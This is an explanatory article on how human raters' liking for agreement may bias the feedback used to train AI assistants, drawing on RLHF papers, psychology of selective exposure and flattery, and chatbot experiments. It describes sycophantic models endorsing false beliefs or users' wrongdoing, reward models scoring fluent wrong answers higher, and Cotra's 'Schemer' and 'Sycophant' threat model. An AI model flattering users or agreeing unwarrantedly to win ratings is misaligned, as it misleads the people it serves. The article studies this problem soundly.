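# Human rater preference for validation over correction as a source of bias in feedback data

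## What would it mean for human ratings to favour validation over correction?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn part of their behaviour from people's opinions of their answers. Developers show people responses, record which ones they like, and train the assistant to write more like them. These recorded judgements are the feedback data, and a rater is anyone who contributes one, from a paid annotator to a user who taps a thumbs-up button. The method relies on people generally preferring better answers. If they also like an answer more because it agrees with them, their ratings will reward agreement even when the user was wrong and needed correcting.

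Validation here means affirming the user's claim, action, work or self-image, whether or not the facts support it. Correction means telling the user that a claim, action or piece of work is wrong or needs qualification.

A user might write that people use only 10% of their brains. This is a myth, since all areas of the brain have a function and people use them nearly all the time. An assistant might warmly agree and suggest ways to unlock the idle potential, or it might reply that the figure is wrong and explain why. A comparison between an answer that agrees and one that corrects is a mixed pair. The brain claim is on a list of 266 misconceptions that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) compiled in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They sorted the list into eight levels of difficulty, according to how likely the model Claude 2 rated each misconception to be true. The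 brain claim fell in the third-easiest level, so a model that endorses it probably has the knowledge to correct it.

### Where the ratings come from

Some companies pay people to compare answers, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic did this. Crowdworkers opened a chat and asked for help with any text-based task they liked. At each turn they saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one, then continued the conversation. Anthropic told the workers that lying isn't helpful but otherwise let them decide what "helpful" meant, and it did not expect them to do much fact-checking. They often preferred answers with broken web links.

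A worker in that scheme is a first-party rater, someone who judges answers to his or her own prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a different, early arrangement at OpenAI, which hired 40 contractors based on a screening test and had them rank answers to prompts that came mostly from its customers. A contractor who ranks answers to a customer's prompt is an independent rater. In the brain example, the customer who wrote the prompt has a belief at stake and may dislike having it corrected. The contractor has less at stake, though he or she may also believe the myth.

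Ratings also come from public voting. On Arena, a website that started out as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that the founders asked for comparisons instead of scores because it is difficult to get so many different users to grade by the same standard. Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that the site had gathered more than 82 million votes by June 2026. Arena uses the votes for public leaderboards and, according to its *How It Works*, passes some of the feedback to model developers to help them build better models.

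The easiest ratings to collect come from buttons inside a product. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down on ChatGPT's responses among the signals OpenAI uses to teach its models. Here the user judges a single answer without seeing an alternative. A user who believes the 10% figure and receives the warm answer sees nothing wrong with it, and never learns that a correction was possible. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback (2025)* describes a system built on "love" reactions, which labels each response in the dataset 1 if the user gave it a love reaction and 0 if not. A sound correction that the user read and accepted without reacting would get a 0.

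### From ratings to a trained assistant

Developers cannot have people rate every answer that a model writes during training, so they train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings and use its scores in their place. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and produces a score, which should be high when raters would have liked the response.

The assistant usually starts as a model that has learned to imitate good answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stage. The model receives a prompt and writes several responses, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely and responses like the lower-rated ones less likely. When this process is repeated many times with a reward model supplying the ratings, it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

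Raters preferred the answers of a small model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained with this procedure to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size. The reward model in that project learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts, and the reinforcement stage then ran on 31,000 prompts without human labels. If agreeing answers tend to win in the rankings, the reward model can also favour them on prompts that no rater saw.

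Developers seldom rely on human ratings alone, though. OpenAI lists correctness, safety and fit with its published behaviour guidelines alongside whether users like an answer, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* combines its love score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. How much a bias towards validation in the ratings affects the finished assistant therefore depends on the weight developers give to each of these signals.

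### What a click leaves out

Suppose a rater sees the brain pair and picks the warm answer. The data include the prompt, the two responses and the rater's choice, but not the reason for it. The rater may have believed the myth and liked that the answer agreed. Or the rater may have had no opinion about brains and thought the warm answer was better written, found the correction long and cold, or been in a hurry.

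Feedback data may not even preserve the strength of a preference. Anthropic's interface let workers indicate how strongly they preferred a response, but Bai and colleagues discarded the comparisons with the weakest preference and gave all the others equal weight. Public data can contain even less information. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses an Arena voting log that gives the two models, the vote, the time, the language, the length of the texts and some labels for the type of prompt. The log does not include the prompts or the answers, so nobody can tell from it whether either answer agreed with the user.

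The reward model is trained only on the text and the rater's choice. Any feature that tends to accompany winning answers helps predict them, whether it is accuracy, length, confidence or agreement. For example, Anthropic's researchers wrote two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One admitted ignorance, and the other was fluent, detailed and subtly wrong. Their reward models scored the wrong one much higher.

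### Which agreement is the failure

Agreement is often the right response. If the user had written that people use all of their brains, "yes, that's right" would have been warranted agreement, and a rater would have been correct to prefer it to a quibbling answer. The same reply to the claim that people use only 10% of their brains is unwarranted agreement, which is validation where the facts or the situation called for correction. Sycophancy, a term that describes the model and not the rater, is a tendency towards unwarranted agreement or flattery.

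Being kind to users is different from validating their false beliefs. An assistant can say that the 10% figure is a myth while also saying that the belief is very common and a good thing to ask about. The user gets the right information without being made to feel stupid. A rater who prefers this to a curt correction is favouring good manners, with no loss of accuracy. But if the only warm answer on offer endorses the myth, the data can't distinguish a preference for warmth from a preference for agreement.

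Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose counting a response as sycophantic only if the user gave a cue (such as a stated belief), the response moved towards that cue, and the move damaged the response's "epistemic integrity", meaning its grounding in evidence and its readiness to correct. A kind correction is not sycophantic under this rule, because politeness alone does not count as moving towards the belief. Agreeing with a true claim is not sycophantic either, because it does no damage. The rule does cover responses that accept a false premise without explicitly agreeing with it, such as answering the claim that people use only 10% of their brains with ten exercises for unlocking the other 90%. The paper is a position paper with a pilot of only 48 items, but the distinction is useful.

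An assistant's agreement rate doesn't show whether it agrees with the right claims. Suppose 60 out of 100 users make true claims and 40 make false ones. One assistant agrees with the 60 who are right and corrects the rest. Another agrees with 30 who are right and 30 who are wrong. Both agree 60% of the time, but only the first judges every claim correctly. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, classify responses by whether the model agrees and whether the user's claim is true. One category is "correcting" a user who was right, so training a model simply to disagree more often would replace one error with another. The researchers also point out that genuine and sycophantic agreement can look identical in a model's output, although the model's internal activity differs between them. To avoid counting ignorance as sycophancy, they considered only questions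 that the model answered correctly when nobody had suggested an answer.

Even a score that counted only unwarranted agreement would show how much a model agrees but not why. *Gotta Catch them all (2026)* argues that a single sycophancy score has this limit, and that two models with the same score may need different remedies.

The same caution applies to ratings. When users are mostly right, their preference for answers that agree with them is largely a preference for accurate answers. A researcher has to know whether the user was right to find fault with that preference. This is easy to check for a question about brains, but much harder when a user asks whether a poem is good or whether to leave a job.

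### Bias and noise

Raters make mistakes, but random mistakes are manageable. Suppose each rater of the brain pair has a 40% chance of choosing the wrong answer through haste, independently of the others. A majority of five raters will then be wrong about 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 raters only about 2% of the time. Across a whole dataset, random mistakes also favour neither validation nor correction. A hasty rater may reject a good correction in one pair and well-earned agreement in the next, so the reward model has no consistent pattern to learn from these mistakes.

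Suppose each rater has a 60% chance of choosing the warm answer because agreement is pleasant to read. A majority of five raters then picks it about 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it about 98% of the time. Adding raters makes the wrong verdict more likely because their errors are biased, meaning that many raters tend to err in the same direction.

Disagreement between raters does not show its cause. Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers chose the same answer in only about 63% of the comparisons that Bai and colleagues checked. Carelessness could explain that figure, but so could a preference among the workers that the researchers didn't share.

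Large-scale feedback data does show shifts in judgement that affect both answers in a comparison. Chen and colleagues analysed 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. Over the whole period, these pairs drew a "both are bad" vote 17.1% of the time on average, and the share for any given pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose within individual voters as well as between earlier and later arrivals, so a change in who was voting cannot explain all of the increase. People seem to have become harder to please as AI in general got better. This increase in strictness is unrelated to agreement, and it did not affect the choice between the two answers, since the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. Comparing answers side by side protects well against an influence that affects both equally. It protects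 much less against a preference for agreement, because only one of the answers in a mixed pair agrees.

A bias toward validation can affect ratings without changing which answer wins. Suppose 80 out of 100 raters would choose the correction on its merits, but ten of them switch because they enjoy being agreed with. The correction still wins by 70 to 30, but the ratings now understate how much better it is. Saying that raters favour validation can therefore mean that they choose the agreeing answer in most comparisons between validation and correction, or only that agreement gains an answer some extra votes. The second claim is much weaker, and evidence for it does not show that people would rather be flattered than told the truth.

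### Where the worry came from

Cotra raised this concern before ChatGPT was released, in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, a September 2021 guest post on the blog Cold Takes. The post compares the people who train a powerful model to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can judge the candidates only by how they come across, and may hire a "Saint" who really wants to help, a "Schemer" with private plans, or a "Sycophant" who does whatever makes the child happy in the short term. Cotra argued that human evaluators are fallible and will sometimes approve of bad behaviour because it looks good on the surface, and that training on their approval then reinforces that behaviour. The examples concerned powerful future systems, such as a financial adviser that puts its customers into Ponzi schemes because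 the returns look impressive.

In *Discovering language model behaviors with model-written evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) then found something milder in existing models. Their simulated users introduced themselves as holding a certain view, for example on politics or philosophy, and then asked a multiple-choice question. Models trained with RLHF tended to repeat the user's view. Cotra and Perez both suspected that flaws in human preferences were the cause, but Sharma and colleagues still considered this unclear when they studied the question in 2023.

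## Do people prefer agreement to correction?

Psychologists studied this question for decades before there were AI answers to rate. Many of their experiments measure which information people choose to read. Others measure how people judge evidence they have already read, or how they feel about someone who praises them. The research on judgement is the closest match to rating AI answers, because a rater comparing two answers already has both on the screen. The research on choice is more extensive, though, and gives the best estimate of how strong the preference is and what changes it.

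### Choosing what to read

In a typical experiment, participants state an opinion or make a decision, such as whether to extend a store manager's contract. They then see the titles or summaries of several articles, half supporting their position and half opposing it, and pick the ones they want to read. In an early version from 1961, Adams asked mothers whether genes or environment mattered more in child development, then let them choose to hear a speech for either side. The mothers overwhelmingly chose the speech that agreed with them. Psychologists call this preference selective exposure, and they call information that supports a person's existing view congenial.

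Later results were mixed. Freedman and Sears reviewed the field in 1965 and found that laboratory experiments were as likely to contradict the idea as to confirm it. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) pooled 91 studies with 300 separate groups and just under 8,000 participants. On average, people preferred information that agreed with their existing views, with an effect size of d = 0.36.

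The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. Suppose participants rate their interest in articles from 0 to 10 and the standard deviation is 2 points. A d of 0.36 then means that congenial articles score 0.72 points higher on average than opposing ones. The two sets of ratings overlap heavily. If both follow a bell curve, a random rating of a congenial article is higher than a random rating of an opposing one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no preference.

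Most of the studies recorded choices instead of ratings. To put these on the same scale, Hart and colleagues divided the natural logarithm of the odds by 1.81. Reversing this conversion turns an effect size of 0.36 into odds of about 1.92 to 1 (0.36 × 1.81 ≈ 0.65, and e^0.65 ≈ 1.92). If 100 people each have to choose one of two articles, about 66 choose the congenial one and 34 the other.

Hart and colleagues describe people as almost twice as likely to select congenial information. That is right when people must choose one of two articles, but too strong when they can take as many as they like. At the same odds ratio, someone who opens half of the opposing articles would open about 66% of the congenial ones, which is only about a third more.

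University students made up 84% of the groups, and most of the experiments took place in laboratories. The 13 groups from other or mixed populations showed a larger preference (d = 0.66), so the general public's preference may be stronger than the overall average. Hart and colleagues found no sign that journals had inflated the average by leaving out weak results.

### What strengthens and weakens the preference

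Individual groups ranged from about −1.5, a strong preference for opposing information, to more than 3. Hart and colleagues explain this variation by two motives, the wish to protect a view one already holds (defence motivation) and the wish to get things right (accuracy motivation). They could not observe the motives directly, so they recorded features of each experiment that should strengthen one or the other. The table gives some of their results, with each d converted into the share of people who would pick the congenial item in a forced choice between two.

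| Condition | d | Would pick the congenial item |
|---|---|---|
| Congenial information more useful for the task | 0.54 | 73% |
| Both equally useful | 0.38 | 67% |
| Opposing information more useful for the task | −0.39 | 33% |
| Topic linked to personal values | 0.51 | 72% |
| Topic not linked to personal values | 0.24 | 61% |
| High commitment to the view | 0.43 | 69% |
| Low commitment to the view | 0.15 | 57% |
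| Low confidence in the view | 0.45 | 69% |
| High confidence in the view | 0.23 | 60% |
| Closed-minded participants | 0.69 | 78% |
| Open-minded participants | 0.11 | 55% |

People's preference for agreement depends most on whether opposing information is useful to them. In experiments where people needed to know the other side's arguments, such as to prepare for a debate, they preferred the opposing articles. This result comes from only 11 groups, but it fits the idea that people will seek out disagreement when they have a use for it.

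Commitment and confidence are easy to confuse, but commitment to a view strengthens the preference for agreement, while confidence in it weakens that preference. Commitment means attachment to a view, for example because a person has put effort into it or defended it in front of others. In four studies that Brock and Balloun published in 1967, smokers showed a preference for congenial messages of between 0.74 and 1.21, while non-smokers, who had no habit to defend, ranged from −0.06 to 0.42. Confidence means feeling sure that the view will withstand criticism. Some researchers raised it by telling participants, falsely, that they were good at forming accurate judgements. Confident people are more willing to look at objections. In everyday life the most committed people are often the most confident too, so the two effects may partly cancel out.

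The preference was about as strong for subjects that affect people's health, money or career (0.39) as for other subjects (0.35). The source mattered more, as the preference disappeared (d = 0.00) when the congenial articles came from people with no expertise, such as a passer-by giving financial advice. All the coded features together explained only about a fifth of the variation between groups, so the table is a poor guide to how any particular experiment will turn out.

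### When there are only two items

A rater usually compares two answers, whereas many of these experiments offered a longer list, and the number of items affects which kind people prefer. Fischer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2008) ran four experiments in which they gave some participants one supporting and one opposing item, and others five of each. In the first experiment, people with ten items preferred the supporting ones (d = 0.46), while people with two preferred the opposing one (d = −0.39). By the conversion above, only a third of that two-item group would have picked the item that agreed with them.

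The reversal appeared in six of the seven groups that had two items. Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi (2013), in *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, report that Fischer's team proposed that with one item on each side, the choice is so clearly between agreement and criticism that people want to be, or at least appear, self-critical.

This offers only limited reassurance about feedback data, even though a mixed pair has exactly one response on each side, because the group most like raters was the exception. In the fourth experiment, the researchers steered some participants towards the quality of the information, which is also what companies ask raters to judge when they ask which answer is better. Those participants preferred the congenial item even when there were only two (d = 0.48, or about 70% in a forced choice). Participants steered towards whether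 each item was for or against their view strongly preferred the opposing one (d = −1.29).

Chaxel and colleagues describe a possible explanation from Fischer and Greitemeyer. People trying to make a good decision look for balance, but when they are trying to pick the best information, they tend to treat agreement with their own view as a sign of quality, so trying to be accurate strengthens the bias.

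How people record a preference may also matter. In the experiments that Hart and colleagues pooled, the average effect was 0.26 when participants rated the items and 0.51 when they ranked them. Hart and colleagues suggest that ranking forces people to compare items directly and makes it more obvious which ones agree with them. But only 18 groups used rankings, and their higher average was not statistically reliable under the more cautious of the meta-analysis's two models.

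### Judging what one has read

All of this evidence concerns what people choose to read next. Raters judge material they have already seen, and Hart and colleagues deliberately left out studies of how people interpret or like such material. The same person's reading choices can differ from their judgments of what they have read.

Chaxel and colleagues showed with shopping decisions that people can collect evidence fairly and still judge it unfairly, even when they have only a weak leaning. Participants in their first experiment considered whether to buy a digital camera and whether to stay at a resort hotel. They marked which way they were leaning on an unlabelled slider, then looked for information in real user reviews. Across three experiments, people who had not yet decided did not tend to choose reviews that supported their leaning, and most said they were aiming for a mix of positive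 and negative ones. But they evaluated the reviews they read in favour of the option they were leaning towards. After they decided, both their search and their evaluation were biased.

The classic experiment on biased judgement is in Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979). They recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had invented, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers swapped the conclusions for half of the students, so that each method supported deterrence as often as it contradicted it.

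The students rated how well each study was conducted, on a scale from −8 to 8. Death penalty supporters gave an average of 1.5 to the study that agreed with them and −1.6 to the one that did not. Opponents rated both studies negatively, but they also gave a lower average rating to the one that contradicted them (−2.1, compared with −0.3). Since the methods were the same on average, the students' existing opinions must have produced the difference.

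This is close to rating a mixed pair, because each student judged the quality of one text that agreed with them and one that disagreed. But the researchers chose students with firm views on a political question, whereas many people who type the 10% brain myth into a chatbot have probably never thought much about it. The two texts were also designed to be equally good. The experiment shows that agreement can decide which of two texts of similar quality people rate higher, but not that they will rate a bad answer that agrees with them above a good one that corrects them.

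Expert judges show a similar bias. For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent 75 journal reviewers versions of a manuscript with the same introduction and procedure but different results. Some reviewers read results that supported their theoretical outlook, and others read results that went against it. Those who read unwelcome results rated the method lower, although it was identical. About 71% of them also noticed a small, accidental inconsistency in the manuscript, compared with 25% of those who read welcome results.

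Mahoney's reviewers resemble paid independent raters more than Lord's students do, because their task was to assess someone else's work by professional standards. Each judged a single text, which is more like giving a score or a thumbs-up than choosing between two answers. The difference in error-spotting suggests one way people could rate unwarranted agreement higher without consciously preferring it. If they check a correction line by line but skim an answer that agrees with them, they will find more faults in the correction.

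In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Koehler (1993) asked advanced science students, and then practising researchers on both sides of the dispute over parapsychology, to assess research reports. Both groups judged reports that agreed with them to be better, and among the students the effect was larger for those with stronger beliefs. It was also larger for general judgments, such as the overall quality of the method, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. Raters who are asked which response is better are also making a very general judgment. Koehler thought some of the bias he found may be defensible, since a surprising result is more likely to come from a flawed study.

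### The person flattered and the person watching

A response can also validate the user personally, by praising a question, a poem or a decision. Psychologists study this as part of ingratiation, which covers flattery, favours, expressions of agreement and other ways of getting someone to like you. In a meta-analysis of experiments, *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, Gordon (1996) found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people evaluated the ingratiator's performance and a significantly stronger effect on how much they liked the ingratiator.

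That gap matters for how companies word their questions. Judging whether an answer is correct and useful resembles a performance evaluation, where flattery helped little. A "love" reaction is much closer to a statement of liking, and a thumbs-up falls somewhere between the two.

Gordon also found that flattery won over the people who received it more easily than those who only observed it. A researcher summarising the workplace findings in Fortune (2016) writes that bosses tend to think better of employees who flatter them, while colleagues who see it tend to think worse of those employees.

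In *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (2002), a series of experiments with college students, Vonk examined why people like those who flatter them. Participants generally liked their flatterers whether or not they thought the compliments were true, according to the trade magazine ISHN, which quotes Vonk as saying that flattery "works because it feels good". In an encyclopedia entry, *Ingratiation*, she writes that observers quickly notice when someone is trying to please, particularly when the flatterer depends on the recipient. But the recipient enjoys the compliment and has little reason to look for a motive.

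A first-party rater, unlike an independent one, is the person being flattered rather than an onlooker. If the pattern carries over, "what a thoughtful question" should get a higher rating from the user who asked than from a contractor who reads the exchange later. Some experiments on selective exposure point the same way. Jonas and Frey (2003) compared people deciding for themselves with people advising someone else. Those deciding for themselves preferred congenial information in all three comparisons (d between 0.24 and 0.63), while the values for advisers ranged from −0.13 to 0.10. The result was more mixed in a later study by Jonas and colleagues. Advisers who only made a recommendation had a weaker preference than people choosing for themselves (0.76 against 2.24), but advisers whose choice was binding had a slightly stronger one (2.76). Apparently, judging on another person's behalf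 is not enough to remove the bias, and feeling responsible for the decision can bring it back.

Onlookers don't always dislike flattery, either. In *Captatio Benevolentiae*, Cavazza and Guidetti had Italian students read a speech by a made-up candidate. Some versions included a sentence praising the audience, which was either the reader's own group or a different one. In the first experiment, 63 students rated the candidate highest when the speech praised their own department and lowest when it included no praise. Ratings for praise of another department fell in between and did not differ reliably from either. Across the two experiments, Cavazza and Guidetti concluded that flattery improved the candidate's image among both the students it was aimed at and onlookers, perhaps because someone who speaks well of others seems kind. An independent rater could reward a warm answer for the same reason.

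Onlookers can also have mixed reactions to praise. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta argue that people who see someone else receive an apparently sincere compliment may react less favourably at first, because they compare themselves with the person praised, but approve of it on reflection.

Flattery does not always work on its recipients. In Gordon's data, its effect varied with how transparent the attempt was, and Cavazza and Guidetti cite studies of shoppers in which a suspected sales motive weakened or reversed the effect of a compliment. *Poisoned Praise* describes the same risk in the workplace, where powerful people who discount a subordinate's praise form a worse impression of the subordinate. But people may not discount flattery completely. An American Marketing Association summary of an earlier paper by Chan and Sengupta reports that consumers kept a favourable gut reaction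 to a flatterer after consciously correcting for the flattery, and that this reaction influenced what followed more than their considered opinion did.

### Flattery from a computer

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested whether people ignore compliments from a computer, which has nothing to gain by flattering them. Each of the 41 participants played a guessing game in which they thought of an animal and the computer tried to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. During the game, the computer gave each participant one of three kinds of feedback: praise they believed was sincere, praise they knew was unrelated to their performance, or neutral messages.

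The people who received meaningless praise were in a better mood, thought they had done better, enjoyed the interaction more and had a higher opinion of the computer than those who received neutral messages. Their responses were similar to those of people who believed the praise was sincere. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, people in this line of research insisted they were not treating the computer as they would treat a person.

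The experiment had about 14 people in each group, so it could not measure the size of the effect precisely. Later results are less consistent. *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson* cites one study that found a similar effect only among people with a lot of computer experience, and another in which flattery improved people's opinion of the computer overall and of its performance. A Japanese study, *コンピュータのメッセージがユーザーの気分と行為選択に及ぼす効果* (roughly, "The effect of computer messages on users' mood and choice of action"), included an animal-guessing game with 60 participants and added a computer that criticised them. The flattering computer made people calmer, but they did not rate it as highly as the researchers had predicted. They liked the critical computer least.

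The sincerity of praise can matter too. In *Sincere praise and flattery* (2023), participants received feedback from faces on a screen. They preferred the face that gave sincere praise to the one that flattered them, and they preferred the flattering face to a neutral one.

These experiments are closer to chatbot ratings than the older work in one respect, because people were evaluating a machine that had just praised them. But Fogg and Nass's participants were not choosing between answers. The alternative to flattery was a neutral message, and nobody had made a mistake that the computer could have corrected. The result supports the idea that empty praise can lead some raters to choose a response when nothing else is at stake, but it does not show what happens when praise replaces useful information.

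### People who want criticism

Other research suggests that not everyone prefers praise. Swann and colleagues have argued since the 1980s that people want others to see them as they see themselves, because this makes the world more predictable. This theory, called self-verification, predicts the same behaviour as a love of praise in people who think well of themselves, but a preference for criticism in people who think poorly of themselves.

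In *Self-Verification in Clinical Depression*, Giesler, Josephs and Swann (1996) told participants that a favourable and an unfavourable assessment of their personality were available, and asked which they wanted to see. Among people with high self-esteem, 25% chose the unfavourable assessment, compared with 64% of people with low self-esteem who were not depressed and 82% of people with depression.

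This is strong evidence against the idea that everybody wants compliments, but weaker evidence that people want correction. The participants who chose criticism already believed they had serious faults, so the unfavourable assessment agreed with them and the favourable one would have contradicted them. Validation can therefore mean agreeing with a user's claim or affirming the user, and the two can conflict. Someone who writes "my poem is terrible, isn't it?" might prefer "yes, it's weak" because it agrees with the claim, or "no, it's good" because it affirms them as a writer. A study of ratings that counts only praise as validation would miss the first case.

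In *Tell Me What I Did Wrong*, Finkelstein and Fishbach (2012) found a preference for criticism that is harder to explain as a preference for agreement. Over five studies, they compared novices with experts in areas such as language learning and environmental action. Students in advanced French classes were more interested than beginners in an instructor who pointed out their mistakes. In the environmental studies, positive feedback was better at motivating novices to contribute to the cause, while negative feedback was better at motivating experts.

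Finkelstein and Fishbach explain the difference by what each group wants to learn from feedback. Beginners are still wondering whether the effort is worthwhile, so praise encourages them, while experts have already settled that and want to know where more work is needed. An experienced programmer who asks an AI model to review some code may therefore be happier with a list of bugs than a beginner would be. But the researchers measured what feedback people sought and how it changed their efforts, not how they rated it, and a student can act on a criticism without having enjoyed it.

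*"Just Letting You Know…"* (Abi-Esber and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people underestimate how much others want constructive feedback. In a pilot study, a researcher with a visible mark on her face, such as lipstick or chocolate, asked people to take a survey. Only 4 of the 155 people told her about it. In five further experiments with 1,984 participants, people who could give constructive feedback consistently underestimated how much the other person wanted it. The settings ranged from imagined situations at work to real feedback between friends, roommates and couples, and practice for a public speaking contest with a cash prize. Asking people to imagine themselves in the other person's place reduced the error.

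People may hold back partly because they prefer to bring good news. In *Enhancing Others Through Information Selection*, Shen, Earl and Albarracin (2025) cite earlier research that found a preference for delivering positive news and flattering feedback. They studied a less direct form of this preference in seven experiments with 3,117 participants. Participants told other people whether a test those people had taken was valid. Telling someone who did badly that the test was invalid can spare their feelings without complimenting them.

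Independent raters may favor validation even when their own vanity is not involved, because they often have to guess what the user would have wanted. If they underestimate the wish for criticism, as Abi-Esber and colleagues' participants did, they may choose the gentler answer for a user who would have preferred the correction. The findings are less informative about first-party raters, because saying that one wants honest feedback is easier than giving a high score to an answer that points out a flaw in one's argument.

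### When agreement wins and when correction does

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments put people in different situations. One of the strongest influences on people's preference is how they intend to use the information. In 1964 Canon led some participants to expect a debate and others to expect to present their own view, and he also varied their confidence. Confident people who expected a debate preferred opposing material (d = −0.55, or 27% choosing the supporting item in a forced choice). Unconfident people who expected to present their own view very strongly preferred supporting material (d = 1.14, or 89%). By the same logic, a user who wants to find the weak points in an essay before a teacher does should welcome criticism more than a user who wants help defending a decision.

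Wanting to be accurate is less effective. Lundgren and Prislin (1998) encouraged some participants to be accurate and others to defend their position. The accuracy group slightly preferred opposing information (−0.18), but so did a control group given neither motive (−0.26). The defence group preferred supporting information (0.42). In a second experiment, people given both motives strongly preferred supporting information (1.24). Telling raters to value accuracy may therefore have little effect on those who also have a position to defend.

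People prefer agreement more strongly when they are rushed. When Smith and colleagues (2007) asked people to prepare a defence of their views, those under time pressure preferred congenial information much more strongly (0.99) than those without it (0.26). In *The Fleeting Gleam of Praise* (1990), Swann and colleagues found that people with a low opinion of themselves chose a critical evaluator when they had time to think, but a favourable one when rushed or distracted. Comparing praise with what one believes about oneself takes more thought than recognising it as pleasant. A quick tap on a thumbs-up button probably reflects that first pleasant reaction more than it reflects a careful comparison.

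People also find correction most attractive when they can still act on it. In experiments by Chaxel and colleagues, people searched evenly until they had made their choice, and only then looked for support. A smudge on the face, a speech that has not yet been given, and the mistakes of a French student who intends to keep learning can all still be fixed. Correction is least attractive to someone who has already acted and is attached to the result, such as a user who has quit a job and asks whether it was the right thing to do.

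## Do people rate AI answers higher when the answers agree with them?

Several teams have tested this directly by giving people chatbots that differ in how readily they agree. Most participants were first-party raters, discussing something of their own such as a quarrel or a political opinion. Most also used only one version of the chatbot and scored it afterwards, so their ratings are more like a score or thumbs-up for a single answer than a choice between two.

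### How much agreement adds to a rating

The most detailed figures come from advice about personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Two of the experiments used disputes from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The researchers picked four posts whose writers were judged to be in the wrong by the voters but not by the model GPT-4o, which approved of what they had done. Participants did not know about the vote. They imagined that they were the writer and read a single reply that either affirmed the writer's actions or agreed with the voters.

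In the remaining experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Some talked to a sycophantic version, which endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. The rest talked to a version that disapproved of what they had done.

Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the difference in points between those who received the sycophantic version and those who received the other one.

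| Rating | Imagined dispute, style also varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source also varied (801 people) | Own dispute, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Would come back with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
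| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to apologise or repair things | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People rated the quality of the sycophantic version 9 to 15% higher. In the live chat, the difference had a 95% confidence interval of 0.27 to 0.66 points. If the two groups were about the same size, this implies a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 points and an effect size (d) of about 0.33. This modest advantage is close to the 0.36 that Hart and colleagues found for people choosing what to read.

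In one of the same project's experiments with imagined disputes, an AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Participants who believed the author was human rated the reply's quality 0.64 points higher than those who were told it was an AI. Agreement raised ratings by 0.90 points, a somewhat larger effect.

People also gave lower ratings to a less agreeable chatbot when they discussed public policy with it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made four versions of the model GPT-5.4-mini by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation starts. They instructed one version to put accuracy ahead of agreement, another to give gentle, supportive answers that could still raise concerns, and a third never to say that the user was wrong. The default version had no added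 instructions. Each of 200 people used one version to discuss three proposals: stricter moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics.

Afterwards they rated the chatbot on five-point scales. The accuracy-first version scored lower than the default by 0.78 points on respect for the user's viewpoint, 0.64 on satisfaction and 0.52 on trust. It also scored lower than both sycophantic versions on respect and satisfaction. These gaps are larger, relative to the length of the scale, than those Cheng and colleagues found. But besides making the model disagree, the accuracy-first prompt included instructions to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise and stop once the model had made its point.

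### The default chatbot already agrees

Surprisingly, neither sycophantic version in this experiment scored significantly higher than the default on any of the three ratings. Subtracting the published differences puts the most sycophantic version 0.03 points above the default on respect and 0.12 points below it on satisfaction.

Hall and Hart found a similar pattern in an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026. Lee (2026) explains in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees") that each of the 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that affirmed their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its ordinary settings. People who had the affirming chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again than people who had the challenging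 one. The ordinary model did about as well as the affirming one.

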